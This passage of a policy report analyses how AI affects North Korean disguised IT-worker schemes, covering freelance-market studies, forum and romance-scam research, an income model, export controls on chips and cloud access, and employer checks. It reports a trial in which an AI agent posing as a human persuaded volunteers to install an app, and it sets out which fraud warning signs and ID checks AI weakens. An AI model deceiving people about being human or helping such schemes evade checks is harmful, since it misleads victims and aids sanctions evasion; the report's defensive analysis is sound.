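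Demand for some freelance work began to fall well before AI agents could do whole projects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected, such as copy-editing, with freelancers in other occupations. After ChatGPT's release, those in the affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Freelancers with good records also lost work and income.

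In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job advertisements on a major freelance platform and found a larger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and programming work had fallen by 21 percent compared with those for work that is hard to automate. More freelancers competed for each remaining job, but those jobs were more complex and paid better. Clients had probably started doing the simplest tasks themselves with a chatbot and kept paying people for the rest.

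Later data suggest the same, though they cover different workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025. Pay changed much less. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hurt young programmers in those years, so AI may explain only part of the fall. An August 2026 Epoch AI poll, listed in its *Economic impact of AI*, found that one in five American workers had AI do work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The poll covered all kinds of work, and none of these studies tracks what remote programmers charge now that agents can do long coding tasks.

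Falling demand may be one reason why Kil-Nam Kang's team in Beijing had its worst quarter in 2025. If demand keeps falling, small freelance projects will probably disappear first, which would cut the scheme's income from the work that agents do best. Disguised workers can often do these projects without a company laptop, a facilitator or a video call. Employers will keep hiring people for work that needs judgment, regular meetings and access to private systems. Disguised workers need more help from facilitators and stand-ins to get those jobs, which also give them more opportunity to steal.

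## What limits the profit, and which limits AI loosens

If AI halves the time a programming job takes, a team of disguised workers could do twice as many jobs. But the team would also have to win the extra jobs and find an identity, and usually a place to keep a laptop, for each one. Romance scammers and criminals on online forums took up AI at about the same time, and studies of both give some idea of how profits change when AI makes only part of a fraud cheaper.

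### AI on the cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies open forums where people discuss hacking, fraud and quick ways to make money online. The title names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents would run most of a criminal business for one person. In "vibercrime", people would use chatbots to write code, but their businesses would work much as before.

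The researchers searched more than 100 million posts for AI-related words. They kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely, some chosen at random and others selected by software. A later search brought the total to 175,290 discussions by July 2026.

Hughes and colleagues found something much closer to vibercrime. Beginners gained little, because ready-made attack programs already did what they needed, and those who tried to write their own with AI couldn't tell which part was broken. Skilled programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary code. Use of Claude for programming spread quickly from January 2026, but the researchers call the improvement "a new baseline rather than a gold rush or profit multiplier". Forum members reported that prices for software work were dropping and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. Many announced that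 they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

AI made more difference to schemes that need a lot of text, such as filling websites with articles to earn advertising money. These schemes were already becoming less profitable, partly because people had begun to ask chatbots instead of visiting websites. The forum members responded by producing even more pages, which earned less each. They also talked more about phone farms, which use real handsets to make false accounts look like separate people. As text became cheaper to produce, they needed more physical equipment to get it past the platforms' checks. Disguised workers use laptop farms for a similar purpose.

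Not all of this applies to salaried fraud. Most criminals on these forums don't sell code, so a lack of programming skill was never their main problem. Disguised workers are paid to write code, so AI should help the weak programmers among them more than it helps beginners on a hacking forum. The falling prices are more relevant, because disguised workers sell the same services on the same freelance sites. In late 2025, one forum member complained that web development was full of people who had built a few projects with AI and now claimed years of experience.

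Hughes and colleagues also saw only what people were willing to post in public. They argue that if AI had transformed the business, a trade in tools and guides would have appeared on the forums. This argument is reasonable for criminals who learn from each other on the forums, but North Korean teams share their methods on private servers.

### AI inside romance scams

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines scams in which someone spends weeks befriending a victim online, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to do the chatting. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior roles, such as managing a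 compound or laundering money.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and gained their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each automated message.

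To find out whether AI could do the chatting alone, the researchers asked 22 volunteers to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made typing mistakes and waited before answering. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the volunteer accepted the excuse. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten volunteers (46 percent) and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the agent.

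A difference of six people is small, and some volunteers may have preferred one app, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers have far more practice. The trial is good evidence that an AI model can keep up a friendship by text for a week, but weak evidence that it would do better than an experienced scammer.

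A disguised worker also has to keep people's trust for a long time, often by text. But colleagues can see whether the code works, and they expect to talk on calls. The trial didn't allow voice or video.

The finding about cost probably does apply to North Korea. Its workers keep so little of their pay that replacing them with AI would hardly save the state any money. The state would gain more if AI let each worker hold more jobs.

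### A simple model of a team's income

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that tests of what an AI model can do are not enough to estimate the harm it may cause. They recommend breaking the risk into parts that people can measure. For a team of disguised workers, a rough version is:

Income = jobs held × monthly pay × months before discovery − payments to facilitators

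A team can hold no more jobs than the smallest of three numbers: how many it has time to do, how many it can win through interviews, and how many its identities and laptop hosts can support.

Suppose a team has time for 20 jobs and enough hosts for 25. It can win up to 50 jobs through interviews, so interviews don't limit it. Each job pays $5,000 a month and lasts six months. The table shows what happens to this invented team when AI doubles the work it can do, then pay falls, then it finds more hosts.

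| Situation | Jobs it has time for | Jobs its hosts can support | Jobs held | Monthly pay per job | Income before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 25 | 20 | $5,000 | $600,000 |
| AI doubles work capacity | 40 | 25 | 25 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Pay falls by 20% | 40 | 25 | 25 | $4,000 | $600,000 |
| The team finds more hosts | 40 | 40 | 40 | $4,000 | $960,000 |

Doubling the amount of work the team can do raises its income by only 25 percent, because it runs out of hosts. If pay then falls by 20 percent, income returns to where it started. With enough hosts for 40 jobs, the team earns 60 percent more than at the start, even at the lower pay.

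Income is the same in the first and third rows, but 25 employers now have a disguised worker inside instead of 20, which is worse for a government worried about stolen technology. The team could also do its 25 jobs with five-eighths of its members and send the rest to other work.

The model treats all jobs alike, although many freelance projects don't need a laptop host.

### What facilitators charge

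Court cases show that facilitators' fees vary widely. The next table compares the fees with the total that employers paid.

| Facilitators | What they provided | Share of employers' payments |
|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | Laptop hosting, paperwork and handling of pay | About 1% |
| Three men in Georgia | Their own identities, laptop hosting and help with employers' checks | About 5% |
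| Erick Prince, Florida | A company that supplied the workers, and laptop hosting | About 9% |
| Kejia Wang and five others, New Jersey and elsewhere | Shell companies, bank accounts and laptop hosting | About 14% |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, Maryland | His own identity and an appearance at an interview | About 30% |

The Georgia and Florida figures come from the Justice Department's November 2025 announcement. One of the Georgia men, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received less than $5,000 each. Prince's share excludes anything the others charged in that scheme received. In the New Jersey case, six facilitators received nearly $700,000 of more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department. Court Watch reports that Vong told the FBI about the 30 percent share.

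People who lend freelance accounts usually get 20 percent, according to Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance who examined North Korean recruiters' files. But the Georgia men lent their identities for much less than Vong did, so there is no standard price. The schemes overlapped in time, so the table doesn't show that fees have risen.

If the invented team pays its facilitators 10 percent at first, it keeps $540,000. If it then has to offer all of them 20 percent to find enough hosts for 40 jobs, it keeps $768,000, which is still 42 percent more.

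High host fees therefore needn't stop a team from growing. Once AI gives a team more working time than it can use, the team gives up very little by taking an extra job, so it would gain even if the new host took half the pay. AI could thus help teams get more hosts, although it can't receive a laptop itself.

### How long a job lasts

Known placements have lasted from about three weeks to eight years, so their length varies much more than the fees or pay considered so far. If the invented team's 40 jobs lasted four months instead of six, the team would keep $512,000 after paying its facilitators 20 percent, which is less than it kept from 20 jobs before AI.

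To keep the same number of jobs, a team has to win new ones as fast as it loses old ones. If it wins five jobs a month and each lasts four months, it will hold about 20 at a time. If employers discover the workers after two months, it will hold only about 10. Early discovery can therefore mean that a team's profit is limited by how many interviews it passes, even if it used to pass enough.

AI can help disguised workers keep a job longer by improving their code and removing language errors. According to SecurityBrief's summary of Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), Western collaborators can also help workers stay in a role longer, and they make identity checks easier to pass.

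But doing more work can also expose a worker. Heiner describes a freelance account that Upwork blocked for excessive activity after a North Korean had worked on it for at least 19 hours. In CyberScoop, the security company DTEX describes jobs that several North Koreans shared. The supposed employee could seem outstanding, but some stayed logged in for four or five days at a time. An AI agent that works through the night could leave similar traces, but these are becoming less useful as evidence because many honest programmers now leave agents running too.

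### Why AI could widen the route

AI already helps disguised workers write code and answer interview questions. Whether they get many more jobs depends mostly on whether they can find more hosts and identities, and there is good reason to think they can. Chapman's fee of only 1 percent suggests that hosts were not scarce. Heiner found recruiters looking for collaborators on GitHub and freelance sites, through false job advertisements in the Philippines, and on a website for disabled people. The recruiters reused much the same scripts, which a chatbot can translate and adapt to each person, making recruiting cheaper.

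Police raids remove hosts, but each raid does less damage when the farms are small. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that officers seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026, or fewer than five per home. With farms of that size, the invented team would need only three or four more homes to go from 25 jobs to 40. iTnews reports in *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* that researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived.

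Job losses caused by AI might also produce more helpers. Hughes and colleagues warn that layoffs could push skilled developers towards fraud. Some might rent out their real names and career histories, which would be more useful to a North Korean team than invented ones.

North Korea's government had recruited 90 top graduates for an AI research centre and was demanding twice the previous monthly earnings from each worker, according to a DTEX report cited by Fortune (2025). The workers may not have met that demand, but it gives the government a strong reason to provide them with AI tools.

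Finally, AI could widen access to technology even if it never raises income, because each extra employer is another place to steal from.

### Why income might hardly change

AI also helps honest freelancers and their clients, and complaints on the forums suggest that this is already pushing prices down. A North Korean team may therefore need AI just to keep its income from falling.

More working time also doesn't help a team that can't win more jobs. The team Nisos watched needed 285 interviews for each offer, and its members spent much of their time applying. If the invented team could win only 20 jobs, doubling its capacity would add no income, and the fall in pay would reduce its income by 20 percent. AI can suggest answers in an interview, but other applicants can use the same help, and some teams still pay foreigners to appear on camera.

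Labour was never the expensive part of the business either. To Vima reports that Koh, a defector, worked up to 16 hours a day in China and shared a two-bedroom dormitory with about ten other North Koreans. Such long days suggest that working time was scarce, but they also show that the state could get more of it cheaply. AI saves the most money where people are well paid, so it would save less on labour here.

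Research on other online crime gives a further reason for doubt. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies that found that the things needed to start a fraud, such as accounts and web traffic, were cheap and easy to multiply, while ways of collecting the money were scarce and grew slowly. For example, a few banks processed the vast majority of purchases from spam advertisements. This limit is probably looser for disguised workers, because almost any bank will accept an ordinary salary. But somebody still has to open each bank account, and every new helper might talk to the police.

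### How to tell which is happening

For now, more placements seem likelier than much more income. Hosts have been cheap and seem replaceable, while pay for the simpler work is probably falling. But most of the evidence predates AI agents that can do long programming tasks, and a few kinds of records would settle much of the question.

The most useful evidence would be the earnings of the same team before and after it began using AI agents. If AI is expanding this way around sanctions, each worker should hold more jobs and bring in more money after fees, and the jobs should last about as long as before. If it isn't, workers may send more applications without getting more jobs or income. Kil-Nam Kang's records from Beijing are the closest available evidence, but they end in September 2025.

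Changes in whom the teams pay would also help show which limits AI has loosened. A team with plenty of AI should stop paying subcontractors to write code and spend more on hosts and stand-ins. If it is short of hosts, their share of the pay should rise. The increase in recruiting that the FBI has reported fits this pattern, but some of the new helpers may only be replacing those the police have caught.

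A count of discovered workers would be much less useful, because it rises when employers look harder. Prosecutors could help more by publishing each job's start and end dates. In the case they announced alongside the Texas raids, they allege that a group of North Koreans earned more than $3 million from about 70 American companies, or about $43,000 per company, compared with about $55,000 in Chapman's case. Without the dates, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the newer jobs paid less or ended sooner.

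## What controls on chips and rented computing can achieve

The AI models that disguised workers use to write code run on chips in data centres. The United States already restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and two proposals would extend control to computing rented over the internet. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would bring the remote use of controlled chips under export law. These proposals could make it harder to train a powerful model but would do little to stop a disguised worker in Shenyang from using one.

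### Renting what the law forbids buying

American controls on AI chips have mostly concerned where a chip ends up. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

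TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and others like it filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

Supporters of new controls argue that a ban on buying chips makes little sense if renting them is legal. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy" when he introduced a third measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. That bill is much milder and would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS.

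### Checking who the cloud customer is

The January 2024 proposal covers companies that rent out basic computing, such as processors and storage, on which customers run their own software. These companies would have to find out whether each customer was foreign. If so, they would have to collect details such as name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, and verify the identities of the customer and any owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same. The proposal sets no minimum rental size, so the checks would apply to somebody renting a single machine.

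Under another part of the proposal, cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce left the technical definition for later, but President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which was behind this part, provisionally set a very high threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the proposal by pointing out that American cloud data centres contained the same kinds of chips that the United States kept from China. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, warned that the reporting duty could deter international collaboration. Cloud companies also had a commercial reason to object, because they would pay for the checks and might lose customers to foreign competitors that didn't require them.

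Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and the rule seems to have stalled since. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still finish that part of the rule without Congress.

The proposed identity checks on foreign customers who rent computing would be a weak defence against the workers described here, because the provider must first decide that a customer is foreign. The duty to verify foreigners would not apply to an American shell company, or to someone who looks like a domestic customer because they opened the account with a stolen American identity. It also would not apply to an ordinary subscription to a chatbot or coding assistant, because the proposal covers rented machines. The AI company decides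 whether to check the identities of those subscribers.

### A bill in Congress and a rule that overtook it

Export law currently lets the Commerce Department control the shipment of a listed item to a foreign country and its transfer within one. The Remote Access Security Act would also let the department control a foreign person's use of the item through a network, where that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Act sets no threshold and bans nothing by itself, so Commerce would have to write rules on which uses need a licence.

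The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as upcoming legislation on 4 December. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

In the meantime, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to narrow the gap. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will sell a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides applications case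 by case.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several working as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work across linked buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

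Suppliers also need a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters don't need the licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The Remote Access Security Act would still let Commerce control the use from abroad of chips in the United States. The November rule doesn't cover this because it works by controlling the shipment of chips, and these chips are never exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

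John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as an important step in closing loopholes and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That is true only of the very best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from January, allows exporters to get licences to sell some slightly older ones to China. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse such licences.

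The industry has until 19 January to comment. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on export controls, expects the threshold and the method of counting linked data centres together to be key issues. It also says the bureau's claims about the legality of some past rentals are contestable. The rule has probably already made large rentals harder. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused related loans.

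It is less certain how firmly Commerce will enforce the rule. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

### How many chips would 5,000 workers need?

Suppose North Korea had 5,000 disguised workers, well above the Monitoring Team's upper figure of roughly 3,000, and AI models generated 2 million tokens a day for each of them. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Nobody could read 1.5 million words a day, so this assumes that each worker runs several AI agents. The whole workforce would use 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second.

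If a server with eight AI chips generates 10,000 tokens a second, about 12 servers would meet average demand. Workers' requests cluster at certain times of day, especially if they keep American office hours, so handling peaks of three times the average would take about 280 chips.

The figure of 10,000 is an assumption. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) gives a real figure of about 14,800 generated tokens a second for a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At that speed, the workforce would need only about 190 chips.

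That is too low, because a model also has to process what it reads, such as instructions, existing code and error messages. Over one day, DeepSeek's service read 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, using an average of 227 servers. Our invented workforce would generate about one-seventeenth as much. If it read in the same proportion, it would need between 13 and 14 servers on average, and about 325 chips at the peak.

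Programming agents read more than chatbots do because they reread the same files at each step. The last row of the table assumes they read 20 tokens for each one they generate.

| Assumption | Servers on average | Chips at three times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens a second per server, reading ignored | 12 | About 280 |
| DeepSeek's published speed, reading ignored | 8 | About 190 |
| DeepSeek's published speeds and its mix of reading and generating | 13–14 | About 325 |
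| DeepSeek's published speeds, 20 tokens read for each one generated | 39 | About 940 |

The true number could be even higher. DeepSeek gets its speed by spreading one model across many servers, which a small installation can't do as well, and models slow down when they work with long documents. A larger model would also need more chips. But the number could also be lower, because newer chips are faster than the H800, a server can store text it has already processed instead of reading it again, and few workers would use 2 million tokens every day.

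Even 940 chips is very few for an AI company. Elon Musk's xAI trained its Grok 4 model in 2025 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips, which is more than 200 times as many and about 600 times the middle estimate of 325. Newer clusters are larger.

The cost is also modest relative to North Korea's income. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. At those prices, the 41 servers needed for 325 chips would cost $14 million to $18 million. That is about 4 to 5 percent of the lowest official estimate of what the workers earned in 2024, and the servers would last for several years.

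### Too small for the thresholds

The Nvidia H200 is rated below 21,000 units, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, so a customer would need more than 570 of them to reach the November threshold of 12 million. Nvidia's specifications imply a rating of about 15,800, which raises the number to roughly 760. The H800 is equally fast by this measure, so the workforce's 325 H800s come to about 5 million units, or 43 percent of the threshold.

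Under the heaviest assumption in the table, the workforce would exceed the limit only if a single data centre or linked group served everyone. Real teams are small and separate. A team of 22, like the one Nisos watched, would need less than a fifth of one server even at its busiest, and would look like any small software business to a cloud company.

An American company that rents even a small amount of computing to North Koreans breaks sanctions, but a chip threshold doesn't help the company find out who its customers are.

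The reporting duty in the 2024 proposal would have missed these workers by an even wider margin, since it covered only training. Using a model also takes far fewer calculations than training one. A model like DeepSeek's performs about 74 billion calculations per token, so a year of reading and writing for the whole workforce would take roughly 1 percent of the 10²⁶-calculation threshold in Biden's order.

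These thresholds suit their purpose. About 760 chips is a tiny fraction of a leading company's training cluster, so the November limit should catch any serious attempt to train a frontier model in one place. A limit low enough to catch disguised workers as well would require licences for the ordinary business of thousands of small Chinese companies, and it would still work only if the workers gave their real nationality.

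Smuggling weakens the controls further. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. The estimate is uncertain because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to investors and chip companies, and the trade statistics it cites also include ordinary servers. The 325 chips needed for all 5,000 workers would use only about half a megawatt, including cooling. If the estimate is even roughly right, that is about one in 3,000 of the smuggled chips.

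### Models that nobody can take back

Disguised workers don't need an account with an American AI company either. They can run an open-weight model themselves, or pay one of the many companies that host them. If Anthropic or OpenAI bans them, they lose only the difference in quality between that company's closed model and the best open one.

That difference is now small. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If the same lag applies to METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, Kimi can handle tasks a little over half as long as those closed models can. That is still far more than Claude could do for the North Koreans Anthropic caught in 2025.

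Raschka worked from benchmark scores, but Epoch AI tested models on its own tasks and found that models that do equally well on benchmarks can differ a lot in paid work. The practical gap may therefore be larger than three months. Still, an older model may be good enough for the websites and small programs that many disguised workers build.

Controls on chips could still affect these workers indirectly. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some of those companies need American chips to train new ones, so the November rule could delay Z.ai's next models. If Chinese developers fall further behind, the workers' free tools will improve more slowly than those of honest freelancers with access to the best American models. At the pace METR has measured, models a year behind could complete tasks only one-tenth as long as the best American models could. The workers would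 find it harder to compete on price and speed, even though they could still do everything they do today.

This effect would be slow, because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. It would also be limited, because American companies release open-weight models too. Raschka put the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders. Stopping every new Chinese release tomorrow would therefore set disguised workers back by only about three more months, as long as American companies kept publishing their models.

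### What North Korea has of its own

North Korea has done AI research for more than a decade. Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies surveyed it in *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, January 2024). The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and North Korean scientists have since published work on recognising face masks, keeping nuclear reactors safe and simulating battles. Some worked with foreign scholars, including in China. This research shows that the country has people who understand the technology, but the work is a long way from training a large language model, which takes far more chips and data.

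Much less is known about the hardware. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported in 2025 that North Korean researchers had used an Nvidia GeForce card, which is made for video games. Resolution 2397 bars every UN member from selling North Korea machinery or electrical equipment, including servers. Hyuk Kim thought sanctions had probably made AI hardware harder to get and warned that North Koreans might rent computing from cloud companies instead. There is no public evidence of a large AI cluster inside the country, but a few dozen servers would fit in one room and could easily go unnoticed.

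North Korean researchers also study foreign models. In February 2025, the state broadcaster Voice of Korea released a video that seemed to show staff at a Pyongyang university institute working with material about OpenAI's GPT-4. The government was also recruiting 90 graduates for a new AI centre, who could learn to run and adapt an open-weight model without being able to build one.

Chinese models are probably the easiest for North Korean workers to reach. Many of the workers live in China, where they can use local chatbots if they have a phone number and, for services that require it, someone's identity card. Nearly all the public cases of North Korean workers using AI involve American products, partly because the cases were published by American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can't see what people ask DeepSeek.

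## What employers, job platforms and payment firms can check

A company that hires or pays a disguised worker can sometimes identify them, which chip controls can't do. On 31 July 2026, eleven governments issued a joint alert with warning signs for job platforms and employers. AI has already weakened several of these signs. It helps much less against checks that require someone to appear in person or have a bank account in the right name, but those checks cost more, and a willing stand-in can pass many of them.

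### What the eleven governments ask

The IC3 alert comes from the eleven governments that make up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its recommendations are not legally binding. The governments ask the most of companies that run online job platforms, suggesting in-person interviews, stricter review of identity documents, and systems that notify staff of unusual account details. They ask employers only to learn how the schemes work and take measures against them.

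Baker McKenzie notes that the FBI had given employers more specific advice in July 2025. It recommended confirming past jobs and degrees directly with the employer or university, comparing the payment accounts of all employees, and withholding access to company systems until the background check is complete. Confirming past jobs is a fairly weak check. Kell (2025) reports in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* that Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, has seen fake employers with a genuine business registration and someone ready to vouch for the applicant.

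The alert has no separate list for payment firms, but they can see patterns that a single employer can't, such as pay for several supposedly unrelated people ending up in one account. The governments also point out that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has North Korea on its blacklist and calls on every country to apply countermeasures. These measures do little good when a payment to a North Korean worker appears to go from a company in Ohio to a programmer in Texas.

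### Which warning signs AI weakens

The alert lists fifteen warning signs, nine for platforms and six for anyone hiring. The governments advise suspicion when several apply at once. Poor language is the only sign they acknowledge AI can hide. The table groups the signs and includes a judgment on whether AI can hide each of the others.

| Group | Warning sign | Does AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents that look forged or edited | Yes |
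| Identity | Language that doesn't fit the claimed country | Yes |
| Identity | A face on video that looks artificial or doesn't match the photo ID | Partly |
| Identity | One document used for several accounts | No, if the platform compares document numbers |
| Device and location | Several accounts on one internet address, or one account on several addresses in a short time | No |
| Payment | A payee with a different name, frequent changes of account details, or a request for cryptocurrency | No |
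| Behaviour | Refusal to join video meetings | Partly, since AI can suggest answers and alter a face |
| Behaviour | Several people seem to share an account | Partly, since AI can keep the writing consistent |
| Behaviour | Very long logins or working hours | Yes, since honest people now leave AI agents running |
| Behaviour | Rates below the market | Yes, since AI lets honest freelancers charge less |
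| Behaviour | False reviews of the account's own work | Partly, since AI can write the reviews but not open the accounts |

AI mostly weakens the signs of disguised remote work that a recruiter can notice in a profile or video call. The signs it doesn't weaken come from records of devices, addresses and payments, which platforms and payment firms have more of than employers do.

Even these records can't show that someone is North Korean. *Ghostcrafting AI* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) reports how 34 people in Bangladesh's online freelance business find and keep work. Some posed as Americans, hiding their location and using borrowed identity documents. They were breaking the platforms' rules, but hiring them doesn't fund North Korea's missile programme. Okta notes a similar overlap between North Korean workers and people who secretly hold several remote jobs.

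Some warning signs are much weaker than those in the alert. Amazon looks for a plus sign in front of an applicant's phone number because, according to Schmidt, most Americans don't write one. But many honest immigrants do, and North Korean applicants who read the interview can leave it out.

### What each check makes the scheme supply

A check is more useful if passing it requires something scarce. The next table lists checks from easiest to hardest to pass.

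| Check | What the scheme has to supply | Where it can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Image of an identity document | A convincing picture with details that match official records | Forgery with stolen details |
| Live video | A face and voice that fit the document | The worker with an edited photo, or a stand-in |
| Matching payee and worker | A bank account in the worker's claimed name | A rented account, or one opened with stolen details |
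| Identity check in person | A person who matches the document | A stand-in willing to travel |
| Laptop collected in person | The same person again, in the right country | The same stand-in |
| Monitoring after hiring | Months of behaviour that fits one person in one place | Nobody can supply this in a single visit |

Software for checking images of identity documents often performs poorly. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven products on licences from Maryland and California and on fakes from a government laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. One rejected more than 97 percent of the genuine documents and accepted over 10 percent of the fakes. Only one product did well on both measures. The department withheld the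 products' names, so employers can't use the results to choose one.

Comparing a selfie with the document works better. Ten of 16 products met the department's minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the typical product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person. That matters here because applicants using a false identity are likely to choose one close to their own age and of the same sex.

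The department also tested 18 products that try to tell a live face from a fake one. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, of the 12 that ask nothing of the user, only one kept its rate of accepted fakes within the limit, at 1.7 percent. The tests used fakes presented to a camera, so they are a poor guide to job interviews, where software can alter the picture before it reaches the call. The FBI suggests asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make an AI-generated video malfunction. This will probably stop working as video tools improve, and it does not detect a real person interviewing in someone else's place.

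Checking that the name on the bank account matched the worker's would have exposed part of Christina Chapman's scheme, because some employers paid wages earned under other people's names into her accounts. But employers have to do more than ask about a mismatch, since workers may have an explanation ready. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes workers who wrote excuses in advance for using personal bank accounts. Kejia Wang also had an answer when a payment company asked him about one name.

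### Meeting the person

Amazon now holds more interviews in person and checks identity at several stages of hiring. *Coinbase Tightens Security with US Training Requirements After North Korean Infiltration Threats* (Brave New Coin, 2025) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase requires all new employees to train in person in the United States, and requires those who handle sensitive systems to be American citizens and give fingerprints.

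In-person checks require staff as well as travel. Coinbase has advertised for someone to investigate warnings from identity-checking software every day and to help verify new employees again when they arrive. Neither company has published how many disguised workers its in-person checks have caught or deterred from applying.

The cost is modest if a company checks only the people it is about to hire. A company that hires 20 of 10,000 applicants, at $1,000 a trip, would spend $20,000, while the online media company in the Massachusetts case lost $63,750 on top of the wages it paid. For a $200 freelance project, the same trip would cost five times as much as the work. A platform could verify a freelancer once and spread the cost over many projects, which is a good reason for the governments to put more of the burden on platforms than on their customers.

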